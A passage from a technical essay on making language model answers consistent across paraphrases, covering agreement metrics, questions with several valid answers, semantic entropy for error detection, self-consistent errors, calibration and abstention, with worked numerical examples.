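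ARCHIVE beat nine other methods on the researchers' own benchmark of 4,703 questions. It has no category for conflicting sources, so a developer would have to detect those separately.

### Three winners and one answer

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Leymah Gbowee and Tawakkol Karman shared the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize. Suppose that the test accepts any of the three names, and that each model below answers five wordings of the question:

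| Model | Different names over five answers | Chance that all three appear | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one winner at random | 2.6 on average | 62% | 0.33 on average | 100% |
| Always names Gbowee | 1 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Always names all three | 3 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The random model leaves any given name out of all five answers with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so the expected number of different names is 3 × 0.87 = 2.6. The chance that all three appear is

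1 − 3 × (2/3)⁵ + 3 × (1/3)⁵ = 150/243 = 62%.

The last term corrects for series with only one name, which lack two names and which the middle term therefore subtracts twice.

The second model scores as well as the third on accuracy and agreement, although it leaves out two of the winners. The first model scores lower than the second on agreement, but its users as a group learn about all three women. A user who asks the first or second model once learns only one name, so random variation is a poor substitute for a complete answer.

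Training for agreement favours a model that always gives the same valid answer over one that varies among several. Suppose a question has three valid names as answers, and a model gives one at a time, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ under every wording. The chance that two of its answers agree is p₁² + p₂² + p₃². This is lowest, at one third, when the three names are equally likely, and reaches 1 only when the model always gives the same name. Which name that is may depend on chance, as in the races between answers that Hwang and colleagues studied. Listing all three names every time would also give full agreement, but training can reinforce complete lists only if the model sometimes produces them.

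### What a developer can hold constant

The simplest option is to always give the same valid answer, which makes sense when people need to coordinate. If two relatives ask where to meet at a hospital with three entrances, they are better off being told the same entrance than being told all three. Always naming the same Nobel Prize winner serves no such purpose.

A second option is to keep the whole set of answers constant, along with the conditions under which each applies. The model then names both Atlanta and Tbilisi whenever someone asks for the capital of Georgia without saying which Georgia they mean. Testers can measure agreement between two responses the same way they measure overlap between retrieved passages. If one wording produces three answers and another produces only two of them, the overlap is 2/3. Computing the overlap also shows which answer is missing, whereas a yes/no judgement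 of agreement does not.

Developers can also hold the distribution constant, so that each answer has the same probability under every wording. The consistency loss that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for MedGemma does this, because it compares probabilities. If the model gives each winner a probability of one third under both wordings, the loss is zero, so it doesn't push the model to drop a name. A constant distribution suits open requests. Two people who ask about their desks can get different tips, but the one who writes less fluently shouldn't get worse tips on average. Checking that the distribution is constant takes many samples. With 100 answers per wording, the 95% margin of error on a share of one third is about 9 percentage points.

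When a question is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user means instead of answering every interpretation, as *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes. The paper's dataset contains 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with possible answers and a clarification question. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the clarification questions, and people revised them where necessary. Once the user has replied, there is often only one correct answer, and the model should then give that answer however the question is worded.

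A clarification question adds a turn to the conversation and helps only if the user has a particular meaning in mind. Asking someone which of the three winners they want would be pointless. Lee and colleagues also warn that detectors that mistake varied answers for ambiguity lead to unnecessary questions, such as whether someone asking where the Colosseum is means the city or the country. The model should also be uniform in when it asks. If it asks for clarification after one wording and answers "Atlanta" after another, it still treats users differently because of their phrasing.

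### Why a complete answer works, and where it fails

If all phrasings of a question have the same valid answers, a model can treat the full set as the one correct response and give it every time. Its responses are then uniform and accurate, and they leave out no valid answer.

Even when a class mixes different questions, a complete answer can sometimes be valid for all of them. No single place name was valid for all four questions about Freddie Mercury, but "He was British and was born in Zanzibar" answers them all.

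This approach fails when a complete answer doesn't fit. A yes/no field can't hold answers to two interpretations, and listeners lose track when a voice assistant reads out a long list. The developer then has to choose between giving a single answer and asking a clarifying question. A single answer may leave room only for a short note that others exist.

Long lists also give the model more chances to be wrong. If each item is independently correct with probability 0.95, a list of three items is entirely correct 86% of the time, and a list of twenty only 36% of the time. The model could instead give the number of answers and list a few chosen by a stated rule, such as the five most recent. To be uniform, it has to use the same rule for every wording.

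The most serious problem arises when the answers are positions in a dispute. A model that always gives equal space to the evidence that people landed on the Moon and to claims that they didn't is uniform, but it misleads users about the evidence. The model therefore also has to describe how strong the support for each position is, and keep that description the same however the question is phrased. Someone also has to decide which positions to include, and a uniform model repeats any mistake in that decision to every user.

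### When a judge counts true answers as inconsistent

Measures of consistency can penalise a model for giving different true answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* includes the instructions given to the language model that judged Con-RAG's long answers. Two answers count as inconsistent if they "provide different information, present different facts", or approach the question in different ways. If a customer asks a bank how to close a savings account, one answer might explain how to do it at a branch and another how to do it by phone. These instructions would count the two answers as inconsistent even if both were correct.

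The judge also can't allow for questions with several valid answers, because its prompt contains the two answers but not the question. Leymah Gbowee and Tawakkol Karman both won the prize, for example, but a judge given only their names can't tell that both answers are correct.

The published scores don't show how often this happened. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, the judge rated 37% of pairs of answers from the untrained Llama model as inconsistent. About 29% of that model's answers to paraphrases were wrong, so up to 57% of pairs could have contained a wrong answer. Errors could account for all of the inconsistency or only part of it. Determining which would require the number of inconsistent pairs in which both answers were correct.

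Con-RAG's accuracy reward for short answers is F1, a word-overlap score that can also be higher for an incomplete answer than for a complete one. Suppose the answer key lists the three Nobel winners separately and each answer is scored against the entry it matches best. "Ellen Johnson Sirleaf" alone scores 1. An answer with all three names joined by "and" has eight words, of which at most three match any one entry, so it scores at most 2 × 0.375/(1 + 0.375) ≈ 0.55. Both answers can get the full consistency reward, so training on the two rewards together would favour the single name.

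The paper warns that enforcing agreement may reduce legitimate diversity, "such as alternative valid perspectives". It also argues that users in fields such as healthcare, finance and law may need the same information every time, even when different answers would all be correct. That is a reasonable argument for giving the same answer each time, but it doesn't justify leaving other valid answers out of it.

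The judge should be given the question and check that the answers don't contradict each other and that each includes the facts no user should miss. Beyond that, answers that add different true facts can count as compatible. Checking only for contradictions would be too lenient. If one answer about a medicine warns against drinking alcohol and another omits the warning, they don't contradict each other, but the omission could harm someone.

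### How varied are answers to open requests?

Open-ended requests are common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 37,426 English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and used another model to sort them. That model labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed.

They then gave 100 of the open-ended queries to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per query from each. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average embedding similarity between a model's responses to the same query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. Responses sometimes shared whole phrases even when the query was paraphrased.

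These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Random pairs of responses to different queries scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that such pairs aren't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs of responses to the same prompt did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

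Counting ideas gives clearer evidence that models give a narrow range of answers, at least for one prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in responses from 43 of the original study's models. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Neither study measured how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

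Users can make the answers somewhat more varied by rewording the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. The number of distinct ideas rose only slightly, from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more responses could not be classified.

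This matters for training on paraphrases. "Write a metaphor about time" and "Write an original metaphor about time that avoids clichés" look similar, but the second also asks for originality. If a developer treats them as paraphrases, training teaches the model to ignore that request. The studies show that many models already repeat themselves without consistency training. Neither study tested models before and after such training, so they don't show how much it narrows the answers.

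### One-word answers to questions of opinion

When an opinion question allows only one position as an answer, answering uniformly means giving the same position for every phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 questions about topics such as education and public policy. Each question had five paraphrases, and the models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

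The researchers measured the share of answers to the paraphrases that matched the most common answer. With five answers and three options, this share can't fall below 40%. The most consistent models, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached about 91%. Chance-corrected agreement between answers to the original questions and answers to their paraphrases was weaker, with kappa ranging from 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

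A model that gives nearly every question the same answer can have high raw agreement but a low kappa. If it answers "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" otherwise, two unrelated answers agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

Some changes in the answers may be justified. One question was whether governments should "eliminate tuition fees", and one of its supposed equivalents was whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who prefers grants for poorer students could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second. One of the researchers checked all the paraphrases alone.

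Models that answered consistently also disagreed with each other. Claude was about 90% consistent with itself, but its answers matched those of the other models only 33% to 48% of the time. A model can therefore give all its users the same verdict on a contested question, while users of another model get a different one. When the format allows, it would be better for a model to consistently give a fair account of the main positions and the reasons for them. These models are at least one generation old, so newer ones may give different verdicts, but one-word answers would still leave no room for that account.

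### Can a model learn to give every valid answer and no invalid ones?

A complete answer set is possible only if the model can learn what belongs in it. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this is sometimes impossible. They consider an unknown, infinite set K of valid outputs, which is one of a known list of candidate sets. An algorithm sees random examples from K and produces a generator. The generator is valid if it can output only members of K. It has breadth if it can output every member of K that was not among the examples. (The paper calls validity "consistency", but it has nothing to do with agreement across wordings.)

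The theorem concerns lists of candidates that are not identifiable in the limit, meaning that no algorithm can always work out from examples which candidate is K, however many it is given. For such a list, no algorithm can reliably achieve both validity and breadth, even as the number of examples grows without limit. The proof requires that a computer can check whether the generator can output a given string, which is true of any model that writes one token at a time, including current language models.

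For example, suppose K contains either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. No number of examples can establish whether a missing number is invalid or just hasn't come up yet. The algorithm could exclude only the smallest number missing from the examples. If one number is invalid, it will eventually be the smallest one missing, and the generator will then be valid and have full breadth. But if all the numbers are valid, the generator will always leave out a valid one. If the algorithm instead includes every missing number, the generator will be wrong whenever one is invalid.

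The proof is by contradiction. If a generator achieved both properties, its possible outputs together with the examples would eventually match K exactly. We could then check strings one at a time and rule out every candidate set that differs from K. That would identify K, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

The theorem concerns infinite sets that a model must learn from examples, so it doesn't stop a model from naming all three Nobel winners. It also assumes that the model sees only valid examples. If the training data also includes examples marked as invalid, a model can achieve both properties for every countable list of candidates. In the number example, the model could treat every number as valid until someone told it otherwise. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to train models on human feedback that includes wrong answers.

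Full breadth is also a demanding standard, since missing a single number violates it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm for generating valid outputs misses far more. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that the algorithm stays valid by moving to ever more restrictive sets, which can leave it with a very small part of K. Later algorithms do much better. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), a valid generator can always cover at least half of K in the long run, measured by listing the members of K in order and counting how many of the first n it generates. Tolerating errors does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a case where a generator's coverage remains zero by this kind of measure, no matter how many invalid outputs it is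 allowed to produce.

A generator can cover half of K on average and still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei give the example of a set that contains all the whole numbers except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k. The share of missing numbers shrinks towards zero, but the gaps grow without limit. They prove that for some lists of candidates, every generator that eventually produces only valid strings must produce almost nothing from arbitrarily large regions of K. If nearby strings have similar meanings, such a region could be a whole topic. A model might then give varied and correct advice overall, but almost none of the valid advice on that topic.

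## Does uniformity hide the model's uncertainty?

When a model makes up a fact, it often gives a different answer each time it is asked. It may say that a little-known painter was born in Lyon, then Ghent, then Turin. Researchers use this to detect errors without an answer key, by collecting several answers to a question and treating disagreement as a warning. If a developer makes the answers uniform, that warning may disappear even though the model is still wrong.

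### Measuring the spread of meanings

One common measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* as a way to detect hallucinations, or invented facts.

A program first samples several answers to the same question. An entailment model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. Finally, the program computes the entropy over the groups:

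H = −(the sum of p_g × ln p_g over all groups g),

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. Suppose that six of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. Then H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If all ten name Canberra, H is 0, and if they name ten different cities, it is ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, a model that was certain of Canberra but phrased its answer in ten ways would also score 2.30.

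Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

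### Rewording the question instead of repeating it

Repeating one wording can miss errors that depend on the wording. If a model always answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another, the entropy is zero for each wording, but 0.69 for the pooled answers. For equally weighted wordings,

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within a wording + disagreement between wordings,

where the last term is the average KL divergence of each wording's answers from the pool. In this example, the whole 0.69 comes from disagreement between wordings. If the model instead named each city half the time under both wordings, the whole 0.69 would come from within them.

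In 2023, Ella Rabinovich and colleagues proposed using a model's consistency across paraphrases to predict how well it answers questions. Paraphrases that change a question's meaning would cause false alarms, because the correct answer may change too.

The two terms also show what each way of enforcing uniformity removes. The consistency loss that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for MedGemma penalises only disagreement between wordings. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% under every wording has no loss, and a developer can still read its uncertainty from that probability. Con-RAG's reward is highest when every sample matches every other, so it pushes both terms towards zero. Voting leaves the model as it was, but passes on only the winning answer:

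| Answers to ten wordings | Entropy before the vote | Answer after the vote | Entropy after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | 0 | Canberra | 0 |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.90 | Canberra | 0 |
| Sydney 6, Canberra 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.90 | Sydney | 0 |

Before the vote, entropy can't distinguish the second model from the third, but it gives a reason to check both. After the vote, it can't distinguish either of them from the model that was right every time. If entropy is zero on every question, all wrong answers tie with all correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.5.

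### Errors that the model repeats

Some errors give no warning even when nobody has enforced uniformity. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. They compared several detectors on such errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets:

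| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

A probe is a small network that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is wrong. It learns from graded answers, here from the same question set it is tested on. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

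Semantic entropy fails largely because of how these errors were defined. The researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, so their entropy is close to zero. Some correct answers vary and get a higher score, which explains why the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative because they don't measure agreement. If consistency training turns varied errors into repeated ones, it could weaken these detectors too, but that isn't certain because the errors in this study arose without such training.

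Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Variation between answers therefore reveals a smaller share of the larger models' errors. These models date from 2024, but GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also repeated errors in the financial study that Bahuguna cites, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

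### Disagreement without an error

Answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. A model that names one of the three 2011 Nobel Peace Prize winners at random is always right, but its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, which is higher than the 0.90 of the model that answers "Canberra" only six times out of ten. A detector with a threshold of 1 would flag the correct answers about the prize and pass the doubtful ones about Australia.

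Raising the entropy threshold lets more errors through, so a developer has to recognise questions with several valid answers before interpreting the entropy. Forcing the model to answer uniformly would also stop false alarms on these questions, but it could hide the other valid answers.

### What training does to the warning

A direct test would apply the same error detector to a model before and after consistency training. The main results in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* cover accuracy and agreement but not error detection, though they allow a rough estimate for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, the hardest of the short-answer sets.

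A user can look for errors by asking each question twice in different words and treating disagreement as a warning. If each question has one correct answer, every pair of answers that disagrees contains an error. Before training, 51.8% of pairs disagreed and 89% of answers to the paraphrases were wrong, so between 89% and 100% of pairs contained an error, and disagreement revealed 52% to 58% of those pairs. After training, 27.7% of pairs disagreed. If the model was as accurate on paraphrases as on the original questions, 75% of its answers were wrong, and disagreement revealed only 28% to 37% of the pairs with an error. The trained model made fewer errors, but a user who asked twice would have noticed a smaller share of them.

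Training a model on its own majority votes can leave a larger gap between agreement and accuracy. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, once with the model's own votes as labels and once with the correct answers. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster with votes than with correct answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after that share reached its ceiling, around step 125. In their main results, training on votes raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%. If the ceiling was close to 100%, the vote-trained model gave the same answer to a problem in nearly every sample, even though about 78% of its answers were wrong.

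Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by giving less weight to questions whose samples contained very few distinct answers. This weighting and a better voting rule together raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 1.5 points over ordinary voting.

They also found that a model's confidence scores drift during training. These scores come from the probabilities of the words the model considers at each step. In a run with Qwen3-8B on another competition set, the scores rose for about 100 steps before they settled. Some of the rise may be justified, since training can make the model more accurate. But a developer who set a confidence threshold before training would let more answers through afterwards and have to set it again using questions with known answers.

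### Calibration when a class mixes true answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap:

ECE = the average of |accuracy at confidence p − p| over all the model's answers.

In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in classifiers that must give every transformed copy of an input the same label and confidence. They built on the total-dissent bound of Wang and colleagues, and the central step also applies to different wordings of a question.

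In the shop example, a uniform assistant can be right for at most seven of the ten wordings. If it answers "60 days" with 95% confidence, it is overconfident by 25 points. More generally, suppose that for a share d of the questions answered at some confidence level, the true answer differs from the most common one in their class. Accuracy at that level is then at most 1 − d, and any confidence above 1 − d exceeds the accuracy by at least the difference between the confidence and 1 − d.

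The assistant could avoid this by reporting 70% confidence for all ten wordings, which would make it perfectly calibrated for the class. But the three customers who asked about a refund would still get the wrong answer, with the same confidence as the seven who get the right one. An assistant that could tell the questions apart could be right and confident every time.

Berman and colleagues also prove that, with two possible labels and at least one mixed class at every confidence level, the overall ECE is at most 1 − k, where k is the smallest dissent of any mixed class. This limit falls as k rises, but it only rules out the extreme case of a model that is almost always right but reports almost no confidence. It doesn't show that mixing questions improves calibration.

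The limit on the ECE is a poor guide to how useful a classifier's confidence is, as one of their examples shows. A classifier has to label 20 points on a circle and must give mirrored points the same label. It can get at most 90% right on one side of the circle and 50% on the other. The limit on the ECE is 0.9 if it reports a different confidence for each side, and 0.7 if it reports one confidence for all points. Yet the classifier can be perfectly calibrated whether it reports 90% and 50% or 70% everywhere, and reporting 70% everywhere hides from users which side to trust.

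Accuracy also has a lower limit. If the model's accuracy is at least m at every confidence level, even with the worst possible choice of common answers, then the model is underconfident whenever it reports confidence below m. For a model that writes free text, m is zero because there is always an answer that is wrong for every wording, so this limit can't be used to show that such a model is underconfident.

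In an experiment with artificial data, researchers trained a network to classify points in space while ignoring their height, and varied how often ignoring height was correct. When it was rarely correct, accuracy was below about 70% and the expected calibration error (ECE) reached about 25%. Both improved as ignoring height became correct more often, while the results of a network without this constraint hardly changed. On photographs of galaxies, where ignoring rotation is correct, stricter constraints raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on the ECE. A correct constraint therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. Both experiments used small networks, not language models.

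### Is it better to be consistently wrong?

The Con-RAG paper describes consistent errors as preferable to unpredictable ones, but warns that a consistently wrong system may look more authoritative and that users may rely on it more.

The case for consistent errors is strongest when the developer has an answer key. If a model answers "Sydney" to every wording of a question about Australia's capital, the developer can find the error with a single test and check a correction with any wording. If the model answers wrongly for only three wordings in ten, a test with one random wording has a 30% chance of finding the error, although the error also misleads fewer users. Without an answer key, the developer can detect only the inconsistent error, by noticing that the model's answers disagree.

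If accuracy is the same, consistency makes no difference to users who ask once, but users who compare answers are better off with inconsistent errors. Two relatives who hear "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in answer to the same question know that at least one answer is wrong, while two who both hear "Sydney" have less reason to check.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Some participants became more confident after seeing the same answer several times, and some became less confident when the answer changed. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had changed its date for the debut of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked further questions and reached the correct answer.

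They then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, using prewritten responses from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

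If the same difference held between inconsistent and uniform answers, a developer who made answers uniform would have to reduce the number of errors by about 16% (1 − 69.7/83.3) to keep users from accepting more wrong answers than before. The real effect is probably smaller, because the experiment put both contradictory statements in one response, whereas users notice a contradiction between wordings only if they ask again or compare answers with other users. The contradictions also occurred naturally in three particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

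The study therefore supports the warning about authority only indirectly. It doesn't test whether consistent errors are easier to predict or correct. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the study also can't show whether contradictions would make people reject correct answers, which would be an argument for uniformity. Even obvious contradictions were a weak safeguard, since participants still accepted about seven in ten of the wrong answers whose explanations contained them.

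### Keeping the warning

A developer can measure how much the answers to different wordings disagree before making them uniform. A system that votes over ten wordings already has all ten answers, so it can store the winning answer with its share of the vote or the entropy of the ten answers. A cache can store the same figure with each entry and return it with every hit.

Consistency training makes it harder to detect a model's uncertainty by checking whether its answers change when a question is rephrased, because the trained model's answers may no longer change. The developer could keep a copy of the model from before training and measure how much its answers vary instead. This doubles the number of models to run, and the questions on which the old model's answers vary may not be the ones the new model gets wrong.

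A second, unrelated model can catch errors that the first one repeats. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two error scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first probe's score + λ × second probe's score,

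with λ chosen on held-out questions. The combination detected self-consistent errors better than the first probe alone in every case tested. Larger second models from a different family helped most, though even models with 3 billion parameters helped. The method requires graded training answers and access to both models' activations, so it doesn't work with models that developers can reach only through a commercial interface.

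The system can also show users how much the answers agreed, but the share of votes is not the probability of being right. In Bahuguna's voting study, even answers that most samples agreed on were often wrong. The developer should instead use graded questions to measure how often answers with each level of agreement are correct, and report that figure. Testing the display on users is also worthwhile, because Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on a model appropriately and others didn't. In their own experiment, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% when the answers came without an explanation, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

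A system can also abstain, or decline to answer, when the entropy is above a threshold. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model gets 60 right in every wording, 20 right in 80% of wordings, and 20 right in 30%, and when it gets a question wrong, it always gives the same wrong answer to that question. Taking the majority answer across wordings gets 80 questions right. The entropies of the three groups are 0, 0.50 and 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.55 the system abstains on the last 20, and all 80 remaining answers are right. If training had first made the model give its majority answer to every wording, all 100 entropies would be zero, and no threshold could separate the 20 errors from the correct answers.

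Real scores overlap more than this, and the system still gives wrong answers that are the same in every wording. If five of the 60 questions in the first group had such answers, the system would answer them too, and 75 of its 80 answers would be right.

A model should abstain on every wording of a question or on none, or else one user will get an answer and another a refusal to the same question. The system can ensure this by computing one entropy for the whole paraphrase class. But a model that always abstains is also perfectly consistent and never wrong, so developers who let a model abstain need to report the share of questions it answers as well as its accuracy on those answers.
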